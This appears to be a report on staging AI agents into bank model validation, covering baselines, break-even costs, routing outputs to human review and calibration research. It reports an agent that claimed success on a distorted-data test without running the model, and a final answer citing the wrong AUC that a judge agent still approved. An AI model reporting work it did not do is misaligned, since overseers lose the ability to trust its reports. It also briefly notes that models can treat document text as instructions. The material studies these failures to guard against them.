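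Being able to undo a step helps the bank only if someone notices that the step went wrong. A draft is easy to correct until the analyst sends it, but an error that nobody notices will stay in it. If a step can be undone, that is a good reason to delay reviewing it but not to skip the review.

Context includes everything an analyst knows that isn't in the file, such as which customers a product was meant for or why the last version of the model failed. A team can write some of this down for an agent. Supplying more documents adds risk, because developers write most of them and a language model can treat text in a document as an instruction. Ahmadi Achachlouei's rule is to treat developers' records as evidence and never as instructions, but nothing yet guarantees that an agent will follow it.

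Applied to the scorecard, these considerations lead to an allocation like this:

| Step | Can someone check it? | Cost of an error | Context needed | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing scores | Yes, exactly | High | Specification | Program |
| Finding stated cutoffs and limits in documents | Yes, quickly | Low if a program compares them | One document | Language model in a fixed workflow |
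| Looking for claims that the evidence contradicts | Only the claims it reports | High | All records, some unwritten knowledge | Agent and analyst |
| Drafting a finding | Yes, with effort | Moderate | The evidence for it | Agent, then analyst |
| Rating severity | No agreed answer | High | The bank's business and past decisions | Analyst |
| Approving the model or waiving a test | No agreed answer | High | The whole validation | Person with the authority |

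### The fault at 0.8

Catching the boundary fault in the scorecard is a good example of a step that belongs to a program. The high bin should begin at a utilisation of 0.8, but the faulty software includes 0.8 in the middle bin. A programmer can cause this by typing "less than or equal to" where the specification requires "less than". The fault gives the applicant a score of 547 instead of 536. This changes no decision at the current cutoff, but it would matter if the bank lowered the cutoff to 545 or used the probability of default to set interest rates.

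Ahmadi Achachlouei's workflow finds the fault by calculating each score twice on a grid of 40 inputs and comparing the results. One program follows the specification in decimal arithmetic, and the other applies the deployed rules in the software's less precise arithmetic. The scores disagree at 0.8, and a separate check shows that the scorecard's test plan had no test at exactly that value. An agent reading the code might notice the same fault or miss it, so the reviewer would still need the test to find out which had happened.

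Fixed tests can miss errors that their planner didn't anticipate. An earlier version of the grid passed a program that sorted applicants into bins using low-precision numbers, but the same program fails 7 of the 40 current inputs. The two scoring programs also share an author and a specification, so comparing their outputs would not reveal a misreading built into both. An agent could suggest inputs that nobody has tried. Once an analyst has approved such a test, a program can run it from then on without the agent.

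### Agents that build a model and agents that check it

Okpala and colleagues gave agents much more of the work in their experiments at Discover. Their modelling team had eight agents. One downloaded the data and split it into training and test sets. Others explored the data, prepared the inputs, chose a type of model and its settings, trained it, evaluated it and wrote the documentation, and a judge agent reviewed their work. The team of validation agents, supervised by the same human expert, then checked the result. As part of checking conceptual soundness, they examined which inputs drove the model's predictions.

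The researchers used three public data sets to compare the modelling team with AutoML, software that tries many models by a set procedure, and with usable solutions that people had posted on Kaggle, a data science website, where they could find them. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that were right with the share of true cases that the model flagged. An agent created the shifted inputs by replacing the numerical inputs with random new values.

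| Data set | Agents' model | AutoML | Agents' model, shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 88.9% | 82.1% | 65% |
| Card approval | About 99.9% | 99.9% | About 99.9% |
| Credit risk | 82.9% | 81.9% | 60.5% |

The agents did about as well as AutoML on two data sets and better on fraud. Their fraud model used CatBoost, which the AutoML software didn't offer, so the difference may come from having more models to choose from. The 99.9% score on card approval would normally make a validator ask whether the answers had leaked into the inputs. Okpala and colleagues had rejected a popular Kaggle solution for the fraud data because of a leak between its training and test data, but on card approval they took the model's steady results on distorted data as a sign that it had captured the patterns well.

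The published log of the credit-risk validation shows how much the human expert contributed. The agent that rebuilt the model crashed, and the expert had to tell it how to load a file. The agent that ran the distorted-data test reported success but had never run the model to get predictions. The expert noticed that there were no results, read the code and sent the work back.

The agent's final answer seems to report the wrong AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks risky cases above safe ones. The answer gives 0.823 for the shifted inputs, but the program's output lists 0.766 for those inputs and 0.823 for a different test. The judge agent still concluded that the agents had "demonstrated proficiency in their tasks". A program that copied the numbers into the report would have prevented this mistake.

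The researchers also reran the agents' code and describe the results as consistent and accurate. But their paper labels the 78% majority of loans in the credit-risk data as defaults, while its reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 22% defaulted. This is another inconsistency that a person can easily miss but a simple calculation reveals.

Ahmadi Achachlouei points out that Okpala and colleagues never compared the model-risk team in their experiment with a deterministic validation workflow. A script can retrain a model with known settings, list its most influential inputs and rerun it on distorted data. Checking the documentation is harder to script, but the agent checked it against a modelling guide that an AI had written for the demonstration. So the results show that agents can carry out the steps of a validation with help, but not whether they add anything to what scripts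 would have done.

### How to tell what an agent adds

Ahmadi Achachlouei's staged design provides the missing baseline. A bank starts with its manual practice, then builds a workflow without language models in which every record is versioned, required tests always run, steps follow a set order and people give approvals. Finally, it adds one agent task to this workflow. If the agent fails or the bank withdraws it, the rest of the validation continues.

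The bank then compares the fixed workflow with manual practice to measure the benefit of organised records and automatic tests. To measure the benefit of the agent, it compares the fixed workflow with and without the agent, keeping the inputs, tests, tools and review instructions the same. If the bank compared the agent directly with manual practice, it would attribute both benefits to the agent.

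Counting faults requires the same care. The scorecard cases contain five planted faults, and the fixed workflow already reports three of them. An agent that reports only those three misses 40% of all the faults, but it has found nothing new. Under the protocol, an agent gets credit for detection only on faults the workflow doesn't report. If it explains the cause of a known fault or drafts the finding well, it gets credit for the hours saved instead.

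Several other rules prevent an agent from looking better than it is:

- Two independent validators score the agent's raw output, before anyone edits it.
- The cases include decoys, which are visible but harmless differences, and the agent loses marks for calling them defects.
- Validators judge whether each test, request or escalation was necessary, so an agent can't play safe by asking for everything.
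- If the agent adopts a false statement by the developers anywhere in its answer, that counts against it, even if another paragraph questions the statement.
- A missing or unusable output counts as missing every fault in that case.

The baseline also changes between rounds. When an agent finds a fault that a fixed check could have caught, the bank adds that check to the workflow before the next round. The agent gets credit for the discovery once, and a program runs the check from then on. Ahmadi Achachlouei calls this fold-back. It stops the bank from paying indefinitely for an agent to do work that a program can do.

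*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a similar approach already in use at Microsoft, where agents investigate faults in a cloud network and repeated solutions gradually become fixed procedures. An agent's procedure first becomes a hybrid, in which a language model only interprets or classifies at certain steps. Among other conditions, this requires at least ten successful runs, with the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of them, and no safety violations. Removing the language model altogether requires at least 50 more successful runs and a person's review of the logic. Over eight months, the share of incidents handled by fixed procedures rose from zero to about 45%, and the agent cost per incident fell by more than 70%.

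Malik's figures come from one organisation, with no controlled comparison. The system handles tens of thousands of incidents a month, whereas a validation team might wait years for 50 similar cases. Network engineers can also see whether a repair worked, but an agent could accept the same false claim in ten validations and appear consistent. For validation, it is safer to promote a check because an analyst has understood and tested it than because an agent has repeated it. It is also useful to let procedures move back, as Malik's system does. When a firmware update changed the format of some output and a fixed procedure failed, the system returned the procedure to the hybrid form until it worked reliably again.

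### Four bad policies with the same score

To test the protocol, Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote five scripts that imitate different ways of doing the agent's task. No real agent was evaluated, so the results show how the scoring works, not how well an agent would do. One script gives the ideal answers, and another, the "parrot", repeats what the fixed workflow reports. The other three also repeat the workflow's reports, but each adds a bad habit: asking for escalation and more evidence in every case, flagging harmless differences as defects, or adopting whatever the developers claim.

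There are six cases, four with faults and two without. Simple metrics ask how many cases a script got right and how many of the five faults it found:

| Script | Cases right | Faults found | New faults found | What the protocol also shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | No false alarms |
| Parrot | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Adds nothing |
| Escalates everything | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
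| Flags harmless differences | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 false alarms on 14 decoys |
| Adopts developers' claims | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Endorses 3 of 3 false claims |

All four flawed scripts find three faults because the fixed workflow had already found them. They also get the same number of cases right, apparently by making opposite mistakes. The parrot and the script that accepts the developers' claims miss the two cases whose faults the workflow missed. The other two scripts report a problem in every case, so they are right about the four faulty cases and wrong about the two clean ones. A bank that looked only at the totals could not tell an agent that does nothing from one that would overwhelm its analysts with false alarms.

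Ahmadi Achachlouei then ran one round of fold-back by adding a check of defaults by segment to the fixed workflow. The parrot's score rose from 4 to 5 of the 6 cases and from 3 to 4 of the 5 faults, although nobody had changed the parrot. A bank could easily mistake such a rise for an improvement in the agent. Under the protocol, the parrot's count of new faults stayed at zero.

The clean separation is partly by design, because the same person wrote the cases, the scripts and the rules for judging them. A real agent would produce ambiguous answers that validators could disagree about. The planned pilot would test this with 24 agent outputs on 12 pairs of new cases, and would count as a failure if validators needed more than half an hour for the typical output. Twenty-four outputs are enough to find out whether the scoring is practical, but far too few to establish a low failure rate.

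### How many hours an agent has to save

An agent that finds no new faults can still be worth having if it saves enough time. Let C be the fixed cost of introducing it, N the number of validations it will help with over a period chosen in advance, c the extra cost per validation apart from staff time, and r the cost of an hour of staff time. If the agent saves h hours per validation, the bank gains N × h × r and spends C + N × c. The gain exceeds the cost when:

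h > (C/N + c) / r

Ahmadi Achachlouei's example uses a fixed cost C of $100,000, a cost per validation c of $100 and an hourly rate r of $150. With 20 validations, the fixed cost is $5,000 per validation, so the agent has to save more than ($5,000 + $100) / $150 = 34 hours on each one. The threshold is about 67 hours with 10 validations and 14 hours with 50.

The $100 running cost accounts for only 40 minutes of the 34 hours, so cheaper AI would hardly change the result. The result depends mostly on the fixed cost and how many validations share it. A small bank may not have enough validations to justify an agent that suits a large one. The period matters too, because the bank pays part of C again if it has to repeat much of its testing whenever the supplier replaces the underlying model.

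The hours saved must also be net of the work the agent creates. Suppose an agent's drafts save 50 hours, but analysts spend 10 hours checking them and 5 rewriting them, and the model's owners spend 3 answering unnecessary questions. The net saving is 32 hours, which is below the break-even figure. Ahmadi Achachlouei sets a stricter test, requiring the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed the break-even figure, so an average saving of 40 hours with an interval from 31 to 49 would fail.

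Extra checks by AI also take money and time, and they don't always help. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) compared three ways of matching classical texts with their translations. An agent cost about 1.8 times as much as a single request to a language model, and an agent with an added audit cost about 5.2 times as much as the single request. The agent's results had fewer defects than the single request's, but the study could not establish that the audit improved them further. At a few dollars a run, the audit would be a small expense for a bank, but its false alarms would take up analysts' time.

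A time saving can also be misleading if it comes from less checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model of how workers delegate to show that time limits can make careful checking infeasible and push workers to hand over more and verify less. The break-even formula would count the missing checks as hours saved, so a bank needs to look at the errors that get through as well as the hours.

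### What consultancies claim

Most published claims about time saved come from firms that sell advice or software. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* says that "model automation" cuts validation time by 30–50%. It adds that the effect of AI and agents "can be even higher", but gives no figure or method for this claim. In *Agentic AI set to drive end-to-end automation of MRM workflows*, a sponsored article about a panel on model risk management, an associate partner at McKinsey said that many banks with traditional automation report validations that are 20–30% faster. PwC estimates that the agent in its own model governance software saves users 20–50% of their time each week.

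These figures aren't enough to decide whether an agent is worth its cost. The McKinsey figures are mainly about conventional automation, which corresponds to moving from manual practice to the fixed workflow. "Faster" may also mean that the report is ready sooner, which can happen because data arrives earlier, without saving any staff hours. None of the figures is net of the time people spend checking and correcting. Independent measurements from 2026 of the hours that agents save in validation are hard to find and may not exist yet.

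On the same panel, Santander UK's head of internal validation described an experience that fits the staged approach better than the article's headline does. Over 18 to 24 months, the bank automated repeatable work such as gathering information. Its fixed pipelines now produce a first draft that sets out the data to examine and the tests to run. The bank is only starting to consider where AI could help, and is still asking how to tell whether AI adds value.

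Suppose a validation takes 200 hours by hand and a fixed workflow cuts that by 30%, to 140. To break even, an agent would have to save 34 of the remaining hours, almost a quarter, after all the checking. If the total saving with the agent is 35%, or 70 hours, the agent has saved only 10 hours more than the workflow would have. Over 20 validations, those extra hours are worth $30,000, and the agent has cost the bank $102,000. A comparison with manual practice would hide this loss because it would credit the agent with all 70 hours, about twice what it needs to break even.

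## How to decide which outputs a person reviews

Once agents have taken over some steps, they can produce more outputs than a team has time to read carefully. The team can choose which outputs to review by estimating whether the loss a review is likely to prevent is larger than the cost of the review.

### When a review pays for itself

The estimate uses six quantities:

- p, the probability that the output is wrong
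- d, the catch rate
- L, the loss from an error that nobody catches
- f, the chance that the reviewer wrongly changes an output that was right
- M, the loss from such a change
- c, the cost of the review

If the output is wrong, the reviewer catches the error with probability d and saves the bank L. If it is right, the reviewer spoils it with probability f and costs the bank M. The review costs c either way, so it pays when:

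p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × M + c

Solving for p gives the threshold above which an output deserves a review:

p > (c + f × M) / (d × L + f × M)

Suppose a review takes an hour at $150, an uncaught error costs $20,000, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors and never wrongly changes a correct output. Review is then worth its cost when the chance of an error is above 150 / (0.6 × 20,000) = 1.25%. If reviewers also wrongly change 4% of correct outputs, at a cost of $2,000 each, this threshold rises to 1.9%. If someone rechecks every suspected error before changing anything, a false alarm costs only the recheck, say $300, and the threshold is 1.35%.

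The loss from an error affects the threshold most. If the reviewer makes no wrongful changes, the threshold is 0.125% for an error that costs $200,000 and 12.5% for one that costs $2,000. If the error costs less than $250, a review never pays, even when the output is certain to be wrong, because the reviewer catches only 60% of errors.

Banks can only guess at these losses, but a rough guess is often enough to decide whether to review an output. In the invented bank, where 5% of outputs are wrong, reviewing an average output pays if an uncaught error costs more than $5,000.

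A low catch rate also raises the threshold, which doubles to 2.5% if reviewers catch 30% of errors instead of 60%. Each review is worth less when reviewers miss most errors, so it makes more sense for a manager to improve the reviews before ordering more.

Reviewers' time can be the largest cost of running an agent. McKinsey found that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent, and the AI's processing 20–25%, according to *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times from an executive at the software company MongoDB. Some of that oversight may be unavoidable, since official rules can require a person's approval however small p is.

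### Ranking outputs when reviewers are short of time

A team that can't review everything above the threshold should rank outputs by net value, which is the left side of the rule minus the right. If some reviews take longer than others, it should rank them by net value per hour. The figures below are invented, again with $150 an hour and no wrongful changes:

| Output | p | d | L | Hours | Net value per hour |
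|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that a segment's calibration is acceptable | 3% | 60% | $100,000 | 2 | $750 |
| Explanation of a failed test at a bin edge | 20% | 60% | $5,000 | 1 | $450 |
| Summary of a long document | 20% | 10% | $5,000 | 1 | −$50 |

The calibration claim comes first for review, although it is the least likely to be wrong. The explanation and the summary are equally likely to be wrong and would do equal harm if they were, but reviewers rarely spot what a summary has left out. Ordinary review of the summary wastes an hour, so the team should check it in a better way, such as having a program confirm that it mentions every required topic.

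### Routing 300 of the 1,000 outputs

The invented bank has 1,000 outputs a quarter, 50 of them wrong, and 300 hours to review them. Its routing rule picks out 300 outputs that contain 40 of the 50 errors. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the outputs they review when they spend an hour on each, but only 30% when they review all 1,000 at 18 minutes each. These two rates are made up, but people tend to catch less as the volume grows and errors become rarer.

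| How the team spends 300 hours | Errors put before reviewers | Catch rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 routed outputs | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| All 1,000 outputs in a hurry | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| 300 outputs picked at random | 15 | 60% | 9 |

Routing catches more errors here, but this result depends on the assumptions. Hurried review of every output would catch more than routing's 24 errors if its catch rate were above 48%. It would also do better if the routing rule were poor enough to send reviewers fewer than 25 of the 50 errors, because they would then catch fewer than 15.

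The comparison also assumes that every error costs the same. Suppose the 40 errors that routing catches cost $20,000 each. If the 10 it misses cost more than $80,000 each on average, hurried review prevents the greater loss. A team can reduce this risk by ranking outputs by net value, which sends high-stakes outputs to a reviewer even when they look sound.

About 1.4% of the remaining 700 outputs are wrong, slightly above the 1.25% threshold. Carefully reviewing them would save about $171 per output and cost $150. The bank doesn't review them because it has no reviewer hours left. With more staff, it could reasonably review them too.

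### Where the error probability comes from

Nobody knows p for a particular output, so a team has to estimate it from signals that tend to accompany errors. Stated confidence is the easiest to get, because the team only has to ask the AI how likely its output is to be right. The team can also look for failed tests, unfamiliar inputs and disagreement between repeated runs.

To measure disagreement, the team runs the agent several times on the same material and compares the meaning of the answers, since the agent may word the same finding differently each time. Suppose two runs disagree on 40 of the bank's 50 wrong outputs and on 260 of the 950 right ones. Then p is 40/300, or about 13%, where the runs disagree and 10/700, or about 1.4%, where they agree. This signal would produce the same routing as in the example. But agreement between runs is weak evidence against an error that the agent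 makes every time, such as accepting the developers' claim about segment B.

A failed test can raise p without proving that anything is wrong. If cleaning the data removes 8% of the records, there may be a good reason, but the outputs affected by the removal are worth checking more closely. Tests also don't depend on the agent's opinion of its own work.

Unfamiliar inputs need a separate signal. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, distinguishes rejection for ambiguity from rejection for novelty. An ambiguous case could plausibly belong to more than one class. A novel case is unlike anything in the data the model learned from, and the model may still be confident about it. For a validation team, the first scorecard for a new product or the first file from a new data supplier would count as novel, and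 a program can flag either by checking a list.

To turn these signals into probabilities, the team needs past outputs known to be right or wrong. With only about 50 errors a quarter, it can estimate error rates for a few broad groups of outputs, but not for every combination of signals.

### How well AI systems estimate their own errors

An AI's confidence is calibrated if, for example, the outputs it rates 90% likely to be right are right 90% of the time. To measure miscalibration, researchers sort outputs into bands by stated confidence and find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share that were right. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each band.

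Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to solve them. The researchers excluded conjectures that turned out to be solved already or badly stated, which left 87:

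| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Actually solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 conjectures, but it solved 9. With a calibration error of 51 percentage points, the probabilities would be useless as values in the review rule, but they still helped to rank the conjectures. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70.

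The AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is here the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model reached 0.71, but this figure is imprecise because there were only nine successes. Validation work is also much easier than open conjectures, so the model is probably not overconfident by the same amount there.

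Routing depends more on how well confidence scores rank outputs by their likelihood of error than on how well the scores are calibrated. An agent that gave 95% confidence to each of the bank's 1,000 outputs would have a calibration error of zero, because 95% of them are right, but its scores would not help anyone choose which to review.

Coding agents have done worse at ranking. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks to agents running on three models from late 2025. Other agents running on the same models then read each finished change to the code, without being able to see test results, and estimated the chance that it worked:

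| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Estimates made before any work began tended to rank the tasks slightly better, though the differences could be chance. In one case, an agent gave a task a 45% chance of success because it might not find a setting the solution needed. An agent that saw the finished code found it plausible and gave it 82%, but the code failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution draws attention away from what made the task difficult, which is a risk for human reviewers too.

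Asking for estimates during the work didn't help much either. Two of the three models usually became less confident as they worked, but almost equally on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

The bank's routing rule would have an AUROC of about 0.76, better than any of these results. We can estimate the effect of a weaker signal by assuming that the confidence scores of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.71, the 300 least confident outputs would include about 29 errors, and reviewers would catch 17 or 18 of them. At 0.58, those 300 outputs would include about 20 errors, and reviewers would catch 12, fewer than the 15 caught by hurried review. Routing catches more errors than hurried review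 only if the AUROC is above roughly 0.65, so a team with agents like these should not route on stated confidence alone.

On short questions, the best models are much better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and measured calibration with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, but five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a bank can't infer good calibration from high accuracy.

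An agent that is well calibrated on single questions may not be well calibrated over a whole analysis. Suppose it takes two steps and is correctly 90% confident in each. The chance that both are right is 81% if errors in the two steps are independent, 90% if they always occur together, and 80% if they never do. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and show that errors are linked across steps in real runs. They tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps, and the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. An agent also can't detect every problem by examining its own reasoning, because the fault may lie in a tool or a data source.

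A team with enough past results can easily correct overconfidence by replacing each stated probability with the past success rate of outputs given that probability. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this kind of correction cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs cut it only to 0.30. But the correction normally leaves the order of the outputs unchanged, so it can't fix a poor ranking.

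Training may improve the ranking. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* reports that after calibration training, most of a model's remaining errors came with low confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training on the outcomes of whole tasks can make a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of failure. Both methods need many tasks with known outcomes, which validation teams rarely have.

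### From reject rules to learning to defer

Engineers designed systems that pass uncertain cases to someone else long before language models existed. Chow (1957) designed an optimal system for recognising characters by weighting errors, rejections and correct readings. In the simplest version of what became known as Chow's rule, rejecting a case has a fixed cost, and the machine answers only if its chance of being wrong is below that cost divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $150 and an error costs $20,000, the machine answers only when it is more than 99.25% sure, and a person reviews the rest.

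Chow's rule is the review rule with d = 1 and f = 0. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that the rule assumes whoever receives the case is always right. The bank's threshold was 1.25% instead of 0.75% because its reviewers miss 40% of errors.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections only when the probability estimates are accurate. When they aren't, the paper proposes a separate threshold for each class. Similarly, if a bank's agent is more overconfident about drafted claims than about numerical results, the bank could set a stricter threshold for the claims.

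Learning to defer drops the assumption of a perfect expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a system to make two choices, what to answer and whether to answer at all. When all errors cost the same and the expert's time is free, the best policy is to hand over a case if:

P(expert is right on this case) ≥ P(AI's best answer is right on this case)

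Whether an AI should hand a case to an analyst depends on how much more likely the analyst is to be right. If the AI is 90% likely to be right and the analyst 97%, the AI should hand the case over. If the AI is 60% likely to be right and the analyst 50%, the AI should keep it. Routing on the AI's confidence alone would send the second case to the analyst and leave the first with the AI. If the analyst's time costs $150 per case and an error costs $20,000, the analyst has to be at least 0.75 percentage points more likely to be right for the handover to cover its cost.

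One way to apply this is to train the AI first, then compare its estimated reliability with the expert's on each case. Mozannar and Sontag give an example where this goes wrong. The expert is always right on the larger of two groups of cases, and the AI can learn only a simple rule. If the AI is trained on all the cases, it fits a compromise between the groups and does badly on both. Training it only on the smaller group and leaving the rest to the expert would work better. The AI and the rule that assigns cases therefore have to be trained together, so that the AI specialises where the expert is weak.

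*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, with several experts, the same comparison applies to the one most likely to be right. A validation team could use this to send software findings and fairness findings to different people. But training a system to do this requires many cases with both the right answer and the expert's answer, and for most validation judgements the team has neither. The team can still apply the principle by measuring how often reviewers catch errors in each type of output and sending them the types where their catch rates are high.

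### Allowing for how people react to the AI

Learning to defer usually treats the expert's accuracy on a case as fixed. But people may put in less effort when the AI seems confident, or draw conclusions from being given a case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a method that accounts for these reactions without having to explain them.

Their method applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives a calibrated probability x that the answer is yes. V(x) is the share of cases that people get right after seeing x. Simply following the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer compares the two:

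- If V(x) is higher, a person decides.
- If following the AI is more accurate, the AI decides alone.

The shape of V also determines what to tell people about the cases they decide. If V is convex (curves upwards), it is best to show them the AI's exact probability. If it isn't, a vaguer signal can work better, for example because a precise one makes people stop looking for evidence.

To estimate V, the researchers recruited 1,501 people online to judge 30 factual statements each, with bonuses for accuracy. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true and, unlike GPT-4o, could search the web. People were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o 73.3%, but they did well on different statements. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following it. They also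 spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain than when it gave 50%.

The researchers used V to predict how accurate five policies would be, and then tested them on 2,000 other people:

| Policy | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
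| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases produced most of the benefit. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they received added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A statistical formula that combined people's answers with the AI's probability would have reached 75.3%, so a better way of combining them would have added little.

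The predictions assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI's signal conveys. This is not quite true. People did somewhat better without AI than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for them. But every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result, which is good given that all but one of the policies were untried when the researchers made the predictions.

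Like the radiologists, people gave the AI too little influence, but mostly because they trusted their own evidence too much rather than the AI's too little. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may judge their own ability well but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the opposite. Validators are professionals, so a bank should not use the cutoffs of 33% and 69%.

The method can also estimate what happens when the AI improves, because V describes the people. A 2026 revision replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had web access and was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy still sent 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5%, but it was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than Sol alone. If people decided every statement while seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These are predictions, since nobody repeated the experiment with Sol, and people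 might treat a better AI differently.

The policy is based only on accuracy, not on the cost of people's time. Reviewing 13.9% of cases to gain 0.4 percentage points of accuracy yields about three extra right answers per 100 reviews. At $150 a review, each extra right answer would cost about $5,000. That would be worth paying to prevent a $20,000 error, but not to correct a minor fact.

### Sampling the outputs that nobody reviews

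Every routing rule misses some errors, and reviewing only the outputs it selects can't show how many. If the bank records errors only in the 300 outputs it routes to reviewers, its data will show none in the other 700. A team that used those data to improve its routing would become more certain that the 700 are safe, whether or not they are. It also wouldn't notice if a new version of the model started making confident mistakes that the old one didn't.

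The remedy is to review a random sample of the 700. A program should pick the sample, because people tend to choose outputs that look interesting or quick to read. The agent should have no way of knowing which outputs the program will pick.

A small sample doesn't give much reassurance. Suppose the bank reviews 50 of the 700 outputs, which contain 10 errors, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see. Each error has a 50/700 chance of being in the sample and then a 60% chance of being caught, or about 4.3% in all. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

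1 − (1 − 0.6 × 50/700)^10 ≈ 35%

In about two quarters out of three, the team would find none of the 10 errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have to sample about 300 of the 700 outputs, which would double its reviewing. Pooling results across quarters takes less reviewing. Over four such quarters, sampling 50 outputs each quarter gives about an 83% chance of finding at least one error, provided the agent and the routing rule stay the same.

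The error rate can still be high when reviewers find no errors in a sample of 50. If reviewers catch every error, a clean sample rules out error rates above about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they catch only 60% of errors, it rules out only rates above about 10%, or nearly 70 errors among the 700. The team therefore needs to know its catch rate before it can interpret a clean sample.

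Organisations can also sample different kinds of output at different rates. A bank might review one in five claims about calibration and one in 50 appendix paragraphs, as long as it picks at random within each group and weights the results to account for the different rates. Reviewers then spend more of their effort on outputs where an undetected error would do the most harm, and every output still has some chance of review.

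In this example, the sample costs $7,500 a quarter and prevents about $8,600 in losses on average, so it roughly pays for itself. It is worth more if the team follows up on the mistakes reviewers find, because one agent can make the same mistake many times. When a reviewer finds that an agent has misread a date format in one file, a program can search the other outputs for the same mistake.

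## When a second AI system checks the first

A team can use sampling to estimate how many errors its routing rule misses, but will find only a few of them that way. An AI reviewer could read all 1,000 of the bank's outputs before any analyst does, which is the main reason to put one between the agent and the analyst. AI review is also cheap. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of them for about 30 cents a paper. At that price, reviewing 1,000 outputs would cost $300, the same as two hours of an analyst's time. The reviewer's speed matters most when the agent takes actions as well as writing, because the reviewer can check each action before it takes effect without keeping a customer waiting.

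The organisers of AAAI-26, an AI conference, used an AI reviewer to cope with the volume of submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how one AI system wrote reviews of papers and a second looked for problems in those reviews. The organisers then read the flagged reviews themselves. The second system never saw the papers, so it could pick out reviews that looked poor but couldn't check whether their criticisms were true.

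### Programs, repeated runs and different models

Deterministic checks are the baseline for judging any added AI, and they catch only what someone wrote them to catch. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) planted faults in 74 short scientific reports. In 49 of them, the report, its results file and its log disagreed, and deterministic checks flagged all 49. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three places, and the checks flagged none. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the right value from the code, though two of its flags were based on wrong calculations. It also flagged 12 of 74 reports that Dong had meant to be clean. Eight of those flags identified real defects that Dong had overlooked, and four were mistakes.

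Dong's auditor did worse on data tables. Programs flagged 92 of 140 faulty tables, the auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The auditor missed all 40 tables with duplicated rows or a shuffled column, because finding those faults requires comparing many rows.

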